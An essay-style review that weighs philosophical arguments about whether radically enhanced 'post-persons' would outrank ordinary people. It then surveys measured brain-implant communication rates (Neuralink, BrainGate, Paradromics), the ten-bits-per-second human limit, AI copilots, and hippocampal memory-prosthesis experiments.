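Buchanan had complained that nobody could say what a higher threshold would be like. The philosopher David DeGrazia tried to describe the beings above it. In his story, set in 2145, genetic modification has produced people who learn ten or twelve languages, notice their own biases, judge correctly under stress and almost always do what they think is right. Some of them conclude that ordinary people are too unreliable to count as full moral agents. DeGrazia says they have about as good a case for ranking themselves above ordinary people as ordinary people have for ranking themselves above animals, though he doesn't say that they are correct.

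The obvious answer is that people can be accountable for their actions and animals can't. DeGrazia replies that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite visitors, so dogs and people also differ in degree. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further and argues that anyone who bases status on respect for persons must accept a higher threshold of status for the radically enhanced.

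Buchanan's argument about dogs is stronger than DeGrazia's. A dog that doesn't bite has learned a habit, and nobody could give it a reason to change its mind, whereas an ordinary person could follow at least part of a moral argument from the people of 2145 and object to it. DeGrazia also never says where the second threshold would fall.

DeGrazia tentatively prefers the interests model, which has no ranks of moral status. Every being that can feel has the same status, and differences in treatment come from differences in what each has to lose. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the dog should go overboard because it would lose less by dying. This model rules out post-persons with a higher status, but it may not protect ordinary people. Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, points out that beings who lived for hundreds of centuries, or had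 pleasures that humans can't imagine, would have interests that humans lack. In a lifeboat with four of them, an ordinary person might be the one who should go overboard, despite having equal status.

### Agar's case that post-persons are possible

Agar agrees with Buchanan that nobody can describe what would put a being above personhood, but he thinks this is to be expected. If the higher status depends on a kind of reasoning, then anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the status. Agar (2013), in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, makes the same point about mice: a mouse that truly understood why people rank above mice would be a person. So the failure to describe a higher status is compatible with there being one and with there being none. To make it likely, he offers an induction:

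1. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels of status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
2. The capacity for practical reasoning has no upper limit. In this it resembles mathematics, where there is always more to discover, and differs from English, which someone could in principle know completely.
3. Three levels fall within the range of minds that people have encountered, so it would be surprising if none fell in the unlimited range above.

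Agar calls this argument stronger than the usual one for intelligent life on other planets, which generalises from one case, but it still seems weak. A sheep differs from a rock because it can suffer, and a person differs from a sheep because a person can reason about what to do. Each step comes with a new kind of capacity, and two steps are poor evidence for a third.

Michael Hauskeller disputes the first step of Agar's induction, arguing that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike people as morally relevant. On this view, rocks have zero status because nobody can hurt or kill them. Anyone who says that ordinary people have a lower status should then be able to name a capacity whose absence makes their deaths matter less, and by his own theory, Agar can't. This doesn't refute Agar, but it leaves him with little support besides the induction.

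Agar also argues that ordinary people should defer to cognitively superior beings about moral status, as students defer to better mathematicians. For example, the claim that 0.999… equals 1 seems absurd to him, but he believes it on mathematicians' authority. David Wasserman objects that Agar expects far too much moral enlightenment from cleverness. He also doubts that superior beings would conclude that they had a higher status.

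Wasserman's attack on deference succeeds, as Agar's own example helps to show. Nobody has to take mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1. If *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…, and subtracting the first from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Post-persons could offer no such proof of their higher status, because by hypothesis ordinary people couldn't follow it. They would also benefit from the conclusion, which is a good reason to doubt it. The philosopher Michael Smith, whom Agar cites in support of moral expertise, had pointed to growing agreement about slavery, women's rights and democracy, and on all three opinion moved towards equality.

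### Agar's case against creating them

Most people who fear the enhanced expect them to behave badly. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat everyone exactly as morality requires, and thinks that ordinary people would suffer anyway. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a supreme emergency, such as a reactor about to destroy a town, it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many. It is not right to sacrifice people merely to bring great benefits to others, which is why there are strict limits on medical experiments.
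2. This protection might come from something in persons themselves, such as their ability to reason. Or it might come from their rank, because nobody involved has a higher status.
3. Human practice supports the second explanation. People feed carrots to rabbits and perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, so beings of higher status may sacrifice those of lower status for benefits.
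4. Post-persons would therefore be entitled to sacrifice ordinary persons for large benefits, which Agar calls "supreme opportunities". Being closely related to post-persons, ordinary people might be ideal subjects for their medical research.
5. Ordinary people would probably get little in return. A monkey whose species helped to produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease doesn't get a place on the waiting list ahead of a human patient.
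6. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people should avoid doing it, even if the danger is only moderately probable.

The victims in this scenario could complain only about whoever created the post-persons, not about the post-persons who sacrificed them.

The third step gives Agar less support than he needs. A monkey ranks below people, but it also can't reason as people do, so both explanations predict that people will think it permissible to experiment on monkeys. Telling the explanations apart requires a case where the victim can't reason and nobody outranks it. Experiments on a few dogs to develop a medicine for other dogs come close. Many people would accept these even if no human stood to gain, but if protection depended on rank, experimenting on a dog to help other dogs would be as wrong as experimenting on a person to help other people. This suggests that persons are protected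 because of something about themselves, and that they would keep this protection if post-persons arrived.

Agar could also be wrong about the size of the gap. Douglas suggested to him that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies, as in McMahan's example. Agar answers that the known gaps are large, which is another induction from the same three levels.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) grants that post-persons may be possible but disputes the fifth step. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Agar should instead compare post-persons with humans who treat animals only as morality allows, which perhaps includes making up for any harm they do. Nobody knows whether monkeys would be worse off if humans behaved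 that way. This objection succeeds because Agar can't assume perfect behaviour and then use bad behaviour as his evidence, but it leaves open whether ordinary people would in fact be compensated.

Douglas also questions the sixth step, using a thought experiment in which a godlike observer of a world with animals but no people must decide whether to add people. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't obviously wrong, since many of the people would have fulfilling lives. In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), Persson makes a similar point and accuses Agar of bias towards ordinary persons. Something can be bad for ordinary persons without being bad overall, and Agar never shows that their losses would outweigh the post-persons' gains.

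This is logically correct. Agar could reply that the gains don't count in the same way, because beings who never exist don't miss anything. That would persuade the many people who think a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. But the reply works only for beings created from scratch. Someone who gets a brain implant already exists and might benefit from it, and Douglas makes this point about status enhancement generally.

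Neither objection to the sixth step implies that ordinary people would be safe. Creating post-persons might be justified if they gained more than ordinary people lost, but ordinary people would still be in danger.

### Higher status, or only a belief in it

Sparrow argues that Agar should focus mainly on whether post-persons would sacrifice ordinary people, not on whether they would be justified in doing so. People abuse animals, including apes that have some claim to be persons, far more than their own moral views could justify. He sees no reason to expect post-persons to be more scrupulous.

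The danger depends on whether enhanced people believe they have a higher moral status and act on that belief. If they had a higher status but didn't believe it, or chose not to use it, nobody would suffer. If they wrongly believed they had it, and had enough power, they could do everything that Agar describes, and it would be unjust as well as disastrous. So even if Buchanan is right that they would not have a higher status, ordinary people would not be safe.

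A false belief of this kind could spread easily. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that even if moral enhancement proves impossible, a bogus science of it could lead to arbitrary inequalities in political power. An implant company could do something similar with a test on which its customers outscored everyone else. But people have believed themselves superior for centuries without any technology, so an implant would add to the danger only if it made the belief more common or gave believers more power.

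Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, is more hopeful. He points out that people should fear being sacrificed only if they can expect it to happen, not merely because it would be permissible. He expects morally enhanced post-persons to be at least as good as the best people now, such as Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector in Lvov who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis. A society of people like Socha would probably look after everyone else. This argument is reasonable for enhancements that improve character, but Agar is worried about cognitive enhancement, and a faster or cleverer person need not have Socha's character.

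### Whether civil liberties depend on similar ability

Enhanced people might take away other people's rights without believing they have a higher moral status, and might do it out of kindness. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler describes how in a chapter quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*. A person with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on certain farms but struggle after moving to a city. Their mind hasn't changed, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Those who can't cope need supervision, and a humane society limits their rights to protect them. Wikler concludes that an enhanced majority could do the same to everyone else, presumably with good intentions.

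For example, enhanced people might use contracts with thousands of interacting clauses, which they could understand at a glance. An ordinary person who signed one could lose their home without understanding why. A court might then appoint an enhanced guardian to sign for them, as courts now appoint guardians for people with advanced dementia.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* replies that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of the incompetent, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict the liberties of the cognitively normal. This works if competence is a fixed standard that ordinary adults will always meet, but Wikler argues that the standard depends on what daily life demands. A better defence might be that the majority has a duty to keep contracts, courts and elections usable by ordinary adults. But the majority doesn't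 fully accept this duty now. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, a later paper by Douglas, observes that people already run democracies too complex for some adults with cognitive disabilities to take part in, and that most think they have the right to. He considers whether "superenhanced" people would have the same right to replace today's institutions with ones that ordinary people couldn't use. Buchanan is confident in equal status, but he worries about this too. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports that he compares it to bridge players excluding people who can manage only Go Fish, a simple children's card game.

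Wikler's argument seems stronger than Agar's because it relies on an existing practice and needs no mysterious new status. But it requires an enhanced majority, or at least a minority with enough control to redesign the institutions that everyone uses. It also isn't clear that brain links would be the cause, since AI could make contracts too complicated for ordinary people to understand even if no one had an implant. AI could also explain a contract to an ordinary person on a screen, in which case they might not need a guardian.

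### Fear of a separate species

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who write on law and bioethics, wanted the law to treat human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes their argument that a new species would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might expect this and kill the newcomers first, so mutual fear would be enough to start a war even if neither side wanted one.

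Bostrom replies that some group might always decide to enslave another, and that societies prevent this with laws and institutions that work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also doubts that there would be two distinct groups, since people would have different enhancements to different degrees, and the enhanced would overlap with the unenhanced. Even now, he says, the tallest 90% of the population could gang up and kill the shortest 10%, but they don't. He adds that Western societies have extended full moral recognition to women, non-white people and men without property, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should exclude anyone else.

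The example about height is less reassuring than it looks, because tall people have no shared organisation and no particular reason to act together, while people with the same implant might share a manufacturer, a network and an interest in how the law treats them. Institutions also protect the weak only while somebody can enforce the rules against the strong. Bostrom makes an exception for anyone who set out to create a being able to take over the planet, who he says would have a duty to ensure that it was humane. For gradual improvements, his reply is convincing. Most differences in ability don't lead to massacres, and Annas, Andrews and Isasi treat an outcome as predictable when a great deal would have to go wrong for it to happen.

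Their argument also fits implants badly, because they were worried about changes that parents pass on to their children. Nobody inherits an implant, so the child of two enhanced people would be an ordinary human until given one, and a surgeon could later remove it. Enhanced people would therefore not be a separate species, though they could still form a class, and perhaps a hostile one.

### What carries over to brain implants

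The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* says that the ethical literature deals "overwhelmingly" with drugs, surgery and genetic techniques. Arguments about moral status mostly follow that pattern, though Agar includes "cybernetic" changes and Sparrow imagines beings with direct neural links who can hardly recognise human speech as a coherent moral claim. Cherry and Fan's *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (2026) still introduces the debate largely through genetics and adds implanted computer chips as a further possibility.

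If a certain kind of reasoning gives a being higher moral status, it shouldn't matter whether the reasoning came from a gene or a chip. But the enhancement would have to change a capacity that bears on moral status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of an enhancement that let someone run at 100 miles an hour, which would be radical but would give no serious reason to think the runner's moral status had changed. The same goes for moving a cursor by thought, however quickly, because an implant that reads from the motor cortex doesn't change a person's reasoning, self-awareness or accountability.

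Gray discusses brain interfaces and reaches the opposite conclusion to Agar's. He imagines people using them to control a stimulator that sets their mood or dampens pain. Since he thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, these people would rank below everyone else. This is hard to accept, because someone who can switch off pain still has a life to lose, and an implant brings new vulnerabilities, such as infection or an attacker who takes control of the stimulator.

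Joining a brain to AI also raises a problem that genetic changes and drugs do not, because much of the thinking may happen outside the person. Suppose a woman reasons far beyond the human range, but only while her implant is connected to an AI on a company's servers. If that reasoning gave her a stronger right to life, the right would weaken whenever the connection failed, which would be strange. People keep their status while they sleep, so perhaps a short interruption doesn't matter. But a man who types questions to the same AI can reach the same conclusions a minute later, so if the AI's reasoning counts towards her status, it should also count towards his. If the reasoning belongs to the AI alone, then the AI is the candidate for higher status, and she is an ordinary person taking its advice.

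## Measurements of how fast people can work a computer through an implant

The fastest speech implants produce text at about half the pace of ordinary conversation. Some people with implants can now move a cursor to select targets on a screen about as fast as a typical person with a mouse. Whether later devices could be much faster depends partly on the electronics and partly on how fast people can decide what they want.

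### How researchers calculate the rate

If a person picks one of *N* equally likely targets and never makes a mistake, each choice conveys log₂ *N* bits. Choosing among eight targets conveys three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one target out of eight. Mistakes reduce the figure. The usual formula for the information transfer rate (ITR) is

ITR = (1/*T*) × [log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))]

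where *T* is the number of seconds per choice and *P* is the proportion of choices that are correct. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies it to a system that identifies one of ten targets every four seconds. With no mistakes, the rate is log₂ 10 divided by 4, or 0.83 bits per second. If one choice in ten were wrong, it would fall to 0.63.

Neuralink uses a different formula for Webgrid, a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* explains the terms. If the grid has *N* squares and the player makes *C* correct clicks and *W* wrong ones in *t* seconds, the rate is

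*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × max(*C* − *W*, 0) / *t*

so every wrong click cancels a right one. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click counts for log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. A player who makes 65 correct clicks and 3 wrong ones in a minute scores 9.8 × 62 / 60, or 10.1 bits per second. In other words, a score of 10 means roughly one correct click a second.

Scores from different tests are not comparable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used targets of varying difficulty, reports averages of 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people using a mouse. The Brainfingers device, which needs no surgery, managed 0.3 to 0.5, less than a tenth of the mouse's rate. Neuralink reports 8 to 10 bits per second for mouse users on its own test. The difference between the two mouse scores comes from the tests, so an implant's score is meaningful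 only when compared with a mouse score on the same test.

### Moving a cursor

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). The company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. By his 133rd day with the implant he had reached 9.51, although only about 15% of its 1,024 electrodes were still working. In January 2026, Neuralink announced that several participants had passed the 8 to 10 range it considers typical of able-bodied people. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week.

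This is the best evidence so far that people can work a computer as fast through an implant as by hand, but it compares the best implant users with typical mouse users. ElonX reports that the record among Neuralink's staff is 17.1 bits per second, set by Bliss Chapman, an able-bodied employee who has since left. He played on a grid of 35 by 35 squares, where each click counts for 10.3 bits, so he was making about 100 correct clicks a minute. The implant users have also had a lot of practice. Arbaugh plays Webgrid every day, which few mouse users have reason to do.

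A good Webgrid score also doesn't mean that someone can write quickly. According to ElonX, people who type by moving a cursor around an on-screen keyboard have a practical limit of about 40 correct characters, or eight words, a minute.

### Typing and speaking

People can write faster through an implant if they try to move their fingers and a decoder matches each attempted movement to a key. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes how BrainGate, a research consortium, tested this method with two paralysed participants. The faster one typed 22 words a minute, nearly as fast as the average person texts, and got 1.6% of the words wrong. But this participant, who had a spinal cord injury, could still speak, and dictating would have been about seven times as fast. Neuralink reports 40 words a minute with a similar method.

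Attempted speech is faster still. T15, the man with ALS who uses a speech implant at home, averages 56 words a minute, according to UC Davis Health (2026). In controlled tests, his system got more than 99% of words right. Its accuracy in everyday use is harder to determine. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79% of his sentences at home as correct or mostly correct. UC Davis Health gives a figure of 92%, which seems to include the 13% that he corrected.

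On 28 October 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached a faster speed, 75 words a minute, in the first week of use. The vocabulary was 125,000 words, about the same size as T15's. The error rate was 5.8%, or about one word in 17 by the calculation in 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading out sentences chosen in advance. The second question matters because reading a sentence aloud takes less thought than composing one.

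T15's sentences average about 11 words. If errors fell at random, a 5.8% error rate would leave mistakes in about half of those sentences, compared with about one in ten at a 1% rate. Somebody has to notice and fix the mistakes, so the faster system may not deliver a correct message sooner.

Speed has changed little since 2023. That year a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, and a team in San Francisco reached 78. Both systems got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. By 2024, T15's decoder got 97.5% of words right, according to Yehya, who writes for UC Davis. Most of the progress has therefore been in accuracy, which patients need most. A healthy person can already dictate to a computer accurately, and would benefit only from more speed.

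Converting words into bits lets us compare these results with ordinary typing and talking. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) counts about one bit per letter of English. Each letter adds little information because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess. At five letters a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
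|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger typing, BrainGate | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger typing, Neuralink | 40 | – | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, T15 | 56 | under 1% in tests | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Skilled typist, by hand | 120 | – | 10 |
| Speaking at a presenter's pace | 160 | – | 13 |

The last column doesn't deduct for errors, and its figures can't be compared with Webgrid scores. A click in Webgrid counts for nearly ten bits because the lit square could be anywhere on the grid, while a letter in this column counts for about one. Someone who scores 10 at Webgrid and types 40 characters a minute with a cursor would get only 0.7 bits per second in this column.

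T15 produced close to two million words in about 3,800 hours of use, or fewer than nine words a minute. His decoder's top speed was rarely the constraint, because he spent much of the time listening to other people, reading, thinking or controlling the cursor. Doubling that speed would make conversation easier, but it wouldn't make him write twice as much.

### Paradromics' 200 bits per second

Paradromics, a company in Texas, has announced that its implant, Connexus, transferred more than 200 bits per second on a test the company calls SONIC. That is about 20 times the best Neuralink cursor scores and more than 30 times the rate of Neuralink's speech participant.

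Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes a test on sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep, and a decoder guessed each tone from the neural activity. The score is the mutual information between the tones played and the tones guessed, which measures how much a guess reduces uncertainty about the tone played. The delay was 56 milliseconds at 200 bits per second and 11 milliseconds at just over 100 bits per second.

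For a demonstration, the company assigned a sequence of five tones to each letter and played passages of text to the sheep. The decoder turned the neural activity back into letters at about the pace of a skilled reader. Because the researchers chose the text and the sheep only heard it, the experiment measured how well electrodes can pick up information that someone else is putting into a brain, rather than how quickly the brain's owner can decide on something and express it.

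That is worth measuring, because a device that loses too much information can't carry speech however fast its user thinks. SONIC also lets engineers compare designs without waiting for a clinical trial. When Paradromics removed electrodes from the analysis at random, the rate fell. It was still rising with the number of electrodes when all 420 were included, so more electrodes would probably raise it further. Paradromics acknowledges that it can't expect performance on SONIC to carry over directly to other uses. In September 2026, the company announced that the first person to use Connexus for speech, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. Her speaking rate would be the figure to compare with T15's.

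An implant can collect and transmit data much faster than its user can communicate through it. Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second from its electrodes and can send about one million to a computer by Bluetooth, according to ElonX. Its best users communicate about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, so an implant that recorded it perfectly could collect data at that rate while its user watched television and communicated nothing.

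Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between how much a device can record, how much a decoder can interpret, and how fast a person can select and confirm what to express. A decoder with enough electrodes might detect a word that someone considered and then rejected. Sending that word would increase the bits transferred without conveying anything the person chose to say. Better recording can still help people communicate, for example by letting the system predict a word that the user only has to accept. Jiang argues that as recording improves, choosing and confirming take up a larger share of the total time.

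Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, makes a similar argument by comparing electrodes to a computer's USB ports. Adding ports gives access to the same processor without making it faster. Serruya has a reason to play down bandwidth, since he is proposing a different kind of device that would replace lost brain tissue, but Arbaugh's results support him. With around 150 working electrodes, Arbaugh came close to matching a mouse, which suggests that a shortage of electrodes wasn't what kept his score near ten.

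### Do people run at ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister argue that people act, perceive and think at about ten bits per second whatever they are doing. Meister described the measure to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. It counts only differences that affect the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

Their first example is a skilled typist. At 120 words a minute, with five letters a word and one bit a letter, the typist produces ten bits per second. To check whether slow fingers explain this rate, as Musk believes, Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it at once, so that hardly any of the measured time goes on moving fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube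 has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising it in 5.5 seconds means taking in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

The game Twenty Questions gives an even simpler estimate. A player who thinks of one thing out of about a million has made a 20-bit choice. If that takes a few seconds, the rate is ten bits per second or less, though no movement or sensory input slows the player down.

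If Zheng and Meister are right, people could not make decisions fast enough to use a much faster connection. They predict that Musk would communicate through his own implant at about ten bits per second and could do as well with a telephone. They believe people overestimate how fast their minds work because being able to do any one of about a thousand things in the next second feels like being able to do them all at once.

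The most common objection is that the estimate ignores most of what brains do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking (Zimmer, 2024). Including them would raise the figure a great deal. But Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, which are what matter for giving instructions to a computer. Unconscious signals might matter more for controlling a robotic body, since balance depends on many corrections that people make without deciding to.

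Jiang raises a better objection. Nearly all the measurements come from people using their natural senses and bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that no existing output has revealed. The cube and card results make such a stream less likely, but they measure how fast people take in and memorise information. Only experiments with a device that reads thoughts directly could show how fast someone could express them through it.

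The figure of ten bits per second is also only approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to as much as 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages, although their method for typing would give 13 for spoken English. The figure of 39 comes from researchers who judged how predictable each syllable was from the one before, which leaves more uncertainty per syllable than judging it from everything said so far. Angle, who runs Paradromics and would presumably like the limit to be high, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that there is a bottleneck but puts the limit at under 50.

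Zheng and Meister are trying to explain why the senses collect about a hundred million times more information than people use, so the difference between 10 and 50 bits per second hardly matters to them. It would matter a good deal in a contest between two people, where someone who could command machines at 50 bits per second might always beat someone limited to 10. But the highest figures come from recognising objects, reading and speaking, which healthy people already do. They don't show that an implant would let anyone decide faster than healthy people can without one.

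### How much of the performance comes from the AI

Part of an interface's speed may come from software that guesses what the user wants. Lee and colleagues measured this in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Four people, one of them paralysed, used electrodes on the scalp to steer a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each one, and to direct a robotic arm to move four blocks around a table. They attempted both tasks with and without an AI copilot, which estimated the user's goal and helped with the movement.

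The paralysed participant gained the most, hitting targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, compared with 2.1 times for the healthy participants. Without it, performance on the cursor task would fall by about 52% for the healthy participants and 74% for the paralysed man, which is one way to measure the AI's share. He couldn't manage the arm without the copilot, so by this measure the AI's share of that task is 100%.

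By the same reasoning, though, all of the performance would be lost without the person. Unless the person indicates which of eight targets is correct, the copilot can only pick at random, and it will be wrong seven times out of eight. The person supplies the three bits that identify the target, and the AI supplies most of the skill needed to reach it. If each share is measured by how much performance is lost without that contributor, the two add up to more than 100% because the task needs both.

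The person contributes less when the goal is easy to guess. Suppose one of the eight targets is right 90% of the time and the other seven are equally likely. The choice then conveys only about 0.75 bits on average, and an AI that ignored the brain signal and always picked the favourite would succeed nine times out of ten. Many everyday tasks are similarly predictable. If someone at breakfast is looking at an empty cup, a robot needs little information from the brain signal to infer that the person wants coffee.

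Copilots also reduce the value of a fast connection. If an AI needs only three bits to select an action, a channel that carries one bit per second delivers them in three seconds, and a channel ten times faster saves only 2.7 seconds. Without the copilot, the user would have to steer the whole movement, and the faster channel would save much more time. Zheng and Meister make the same point about paralysed people who can still talk. They could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words, such as "Siri: sip beer", and leave the machine to work out the rest.

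### Giving instructions to an AI agent

The same thing happens when a person delegates a whole job. A 50-word instruction takes 40 seconds at 75 words a minute, the speed of Neuralink's speech participant, and 20 seconds at 150 words a minute, the speed of ordinary speech. With a hypothetical interface ten times faster than speech, it would take two seconds.

| How the person gives the instruction | Time to give it | Whole job if the AI works for an hour | Whole job if the AI works for 10 seconds |
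|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's speech implant | 40 s | 3,640 s | 50 s |
| Ordinary speech | 20 s | 3,620 s | 30 s |
| Imaginary interface | 2 s | 3,602 s | 12 s |

If the agent works for an hour, the imaginary interface saves 18 seconds compared with speech, or about 0.5% of the total time. If the agent works for ten seconds, it makes the whole job 2.5 times as fast. The saving falls below 10% once the agent works for more than 160 seconds. Today's implant is slower than speech in both cases.

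Even the 2.5-fold speedup is an overestimate. People usually compose a sentence while saying it, so dictating 50 words in two seconds would mean thinking of them in two seconds too. That is 1,500 words a minute, or about 125 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, more than twice the highest rate they found for any task. A person who had worked out the instruction beforehand could send it that quickly, but the total should include the time spent working it out and the time spent reading the reply. With 20 seconds of thinking and 50 of reading added, the job takes 100 seconds by speech and 82 by the imaginary interface, which is only 1.2 times as fast.

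The ten-second case resembles work in which a person and a machine take short turns, and each turn depends on the last. Examples include revising a picture with a fast image generator, steering a robot through rubble, flying a drone and playing a strategy game. Work that AI agents do for hours at a time, as in most software projects, falls under the first case. As agents take on longer tasks, more work falls under the first case and connection speed matters less.

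Even fast work rarely requires instructions 50 words long. A drone pilot or video game player needs to send a few bits at the right moment, so delay matters more than capacity. Paradromics illustrates this with a Super Mario game that becomes clumsy with an added delay of 200 milliseconds and unplayable with 500. An implant with a delay of 11 milliseconds would be excellent for such a game, but so is an ordinary controller. An AI playing alone would be faster than a person using either. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of matches in StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, let programs compete against people only after slowing the programs to a human rate of action.

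An implant might have an advantage over a keyboard or microphone for someone whose hands and voice are both busy. A surgeon could move a camera by thought while holding two instruments and talking to a nurse. How much this would help depends on whether people can make two streams of decisions at once. The evidence that Zheng and Meister review suggests that when two tasks compete for attention, people have to finish deciding about one before they can start on the other. The surgeon would save the time it takes to put down an instrument, but would still have to stop thinking about the incision to decide where the camera should point.

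## Experiments on raising human ability with stimulation, implants and AI assistance

A device might improve memory or reasoning directly, as well as speed up communication, but nobody has yet built one that makes a healthy person markedly more capable. The best results so far are in memory. Electrodes implanted in the brain have helped some epilepsy patients remember more, mostly those whose memory was poor to begin with, and magnetic pulses through the skull have modestly improved memory in healthy volunteers.

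### Memory prostheses in epilepsy patients

Most experiments on stimulating memory from inside the brain rely on people whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and patients can volunteer for memory tests before the electrodes come out.

The most ambitious device is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories of events. Signals in the hippocampus pass from a region called CA3 to another, CA1. Researchers record both regions while a patient memorises pictures, then build a model that uses the activity in CA3 to predict how CA1 should fire when a memory forms successfully. When the patient looks at new pictures, electrodes deliver the predicted pattern to CA1. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that the first human trial improved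 performance by about 35% in eight patients, but that nobody has established how general the effect is.

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, studied 25 patients, some of whom had also suffered head injuries. Each patient saw 100 to 150 pictures and picked each one out of a small set a few seconds later. At least 15 minutes after the session, they rated how familiar old and new pictures looked. For about a third of the pictures, patients had received four seconds of stimulation in the pattern the model recommended. For another third, the pattern was random or meant for a different kind of picture, and for the rest they received no stimulation. The table gives the share of pictures that patients recognised correctly.

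| Patients | Number | No stimulation | Recommended pattern | Wrong or random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated milder head impacts | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The recommended pattern raised recognition by about ten percentage points in every group. The wrong pattern didn't, so the benefit seems to come from the pattern and not just the current. But the researchers left out pictures of buildings, because one version of the model had always made patients worse at remembering them. They said the category was badly defined and mixed houses with bridges and arenas. That may be right, but leaving out a category after seeing it fail makes the average look better than it was.

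A later experiment came closer to writing specific content into the brain. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used each patient's own recordings to work out a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories, such as animals and vehicles. They then delivered each pattern while the patient looked at something from its category. Fourteen patients gave 67 usable combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened in five. When the pattern belonged to the wrong category, memory improved in seven and worsened in nine.

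These results are weak. Each combination depended on six or seven stimulated pictures, and the researchers put the statistical power at about 10%, so they would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. Nearly all the improvements were in patients who had impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain. The matching pattern didn't improve memory for any category in the four patients who had electrodes on both sides and intact memory. Even when the stimulation worked, it only helped patients remember a vehicle they were already looking at, and did not make anyone see or think of a vehicle that wasn't there.

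### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

A simpler method times the stimulation without regard to what the person is trying to remember. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients who studied lists of words and later recalled as many as they could. In 39 of the 61 sessions, software stimulated the left temporal lobe when it detected brain activity that usually comes before forgetting. In the other 22, stimulation came at random moments. The timed stimulation raised recall by 12.4%, while the random stimulation made no significant difference.

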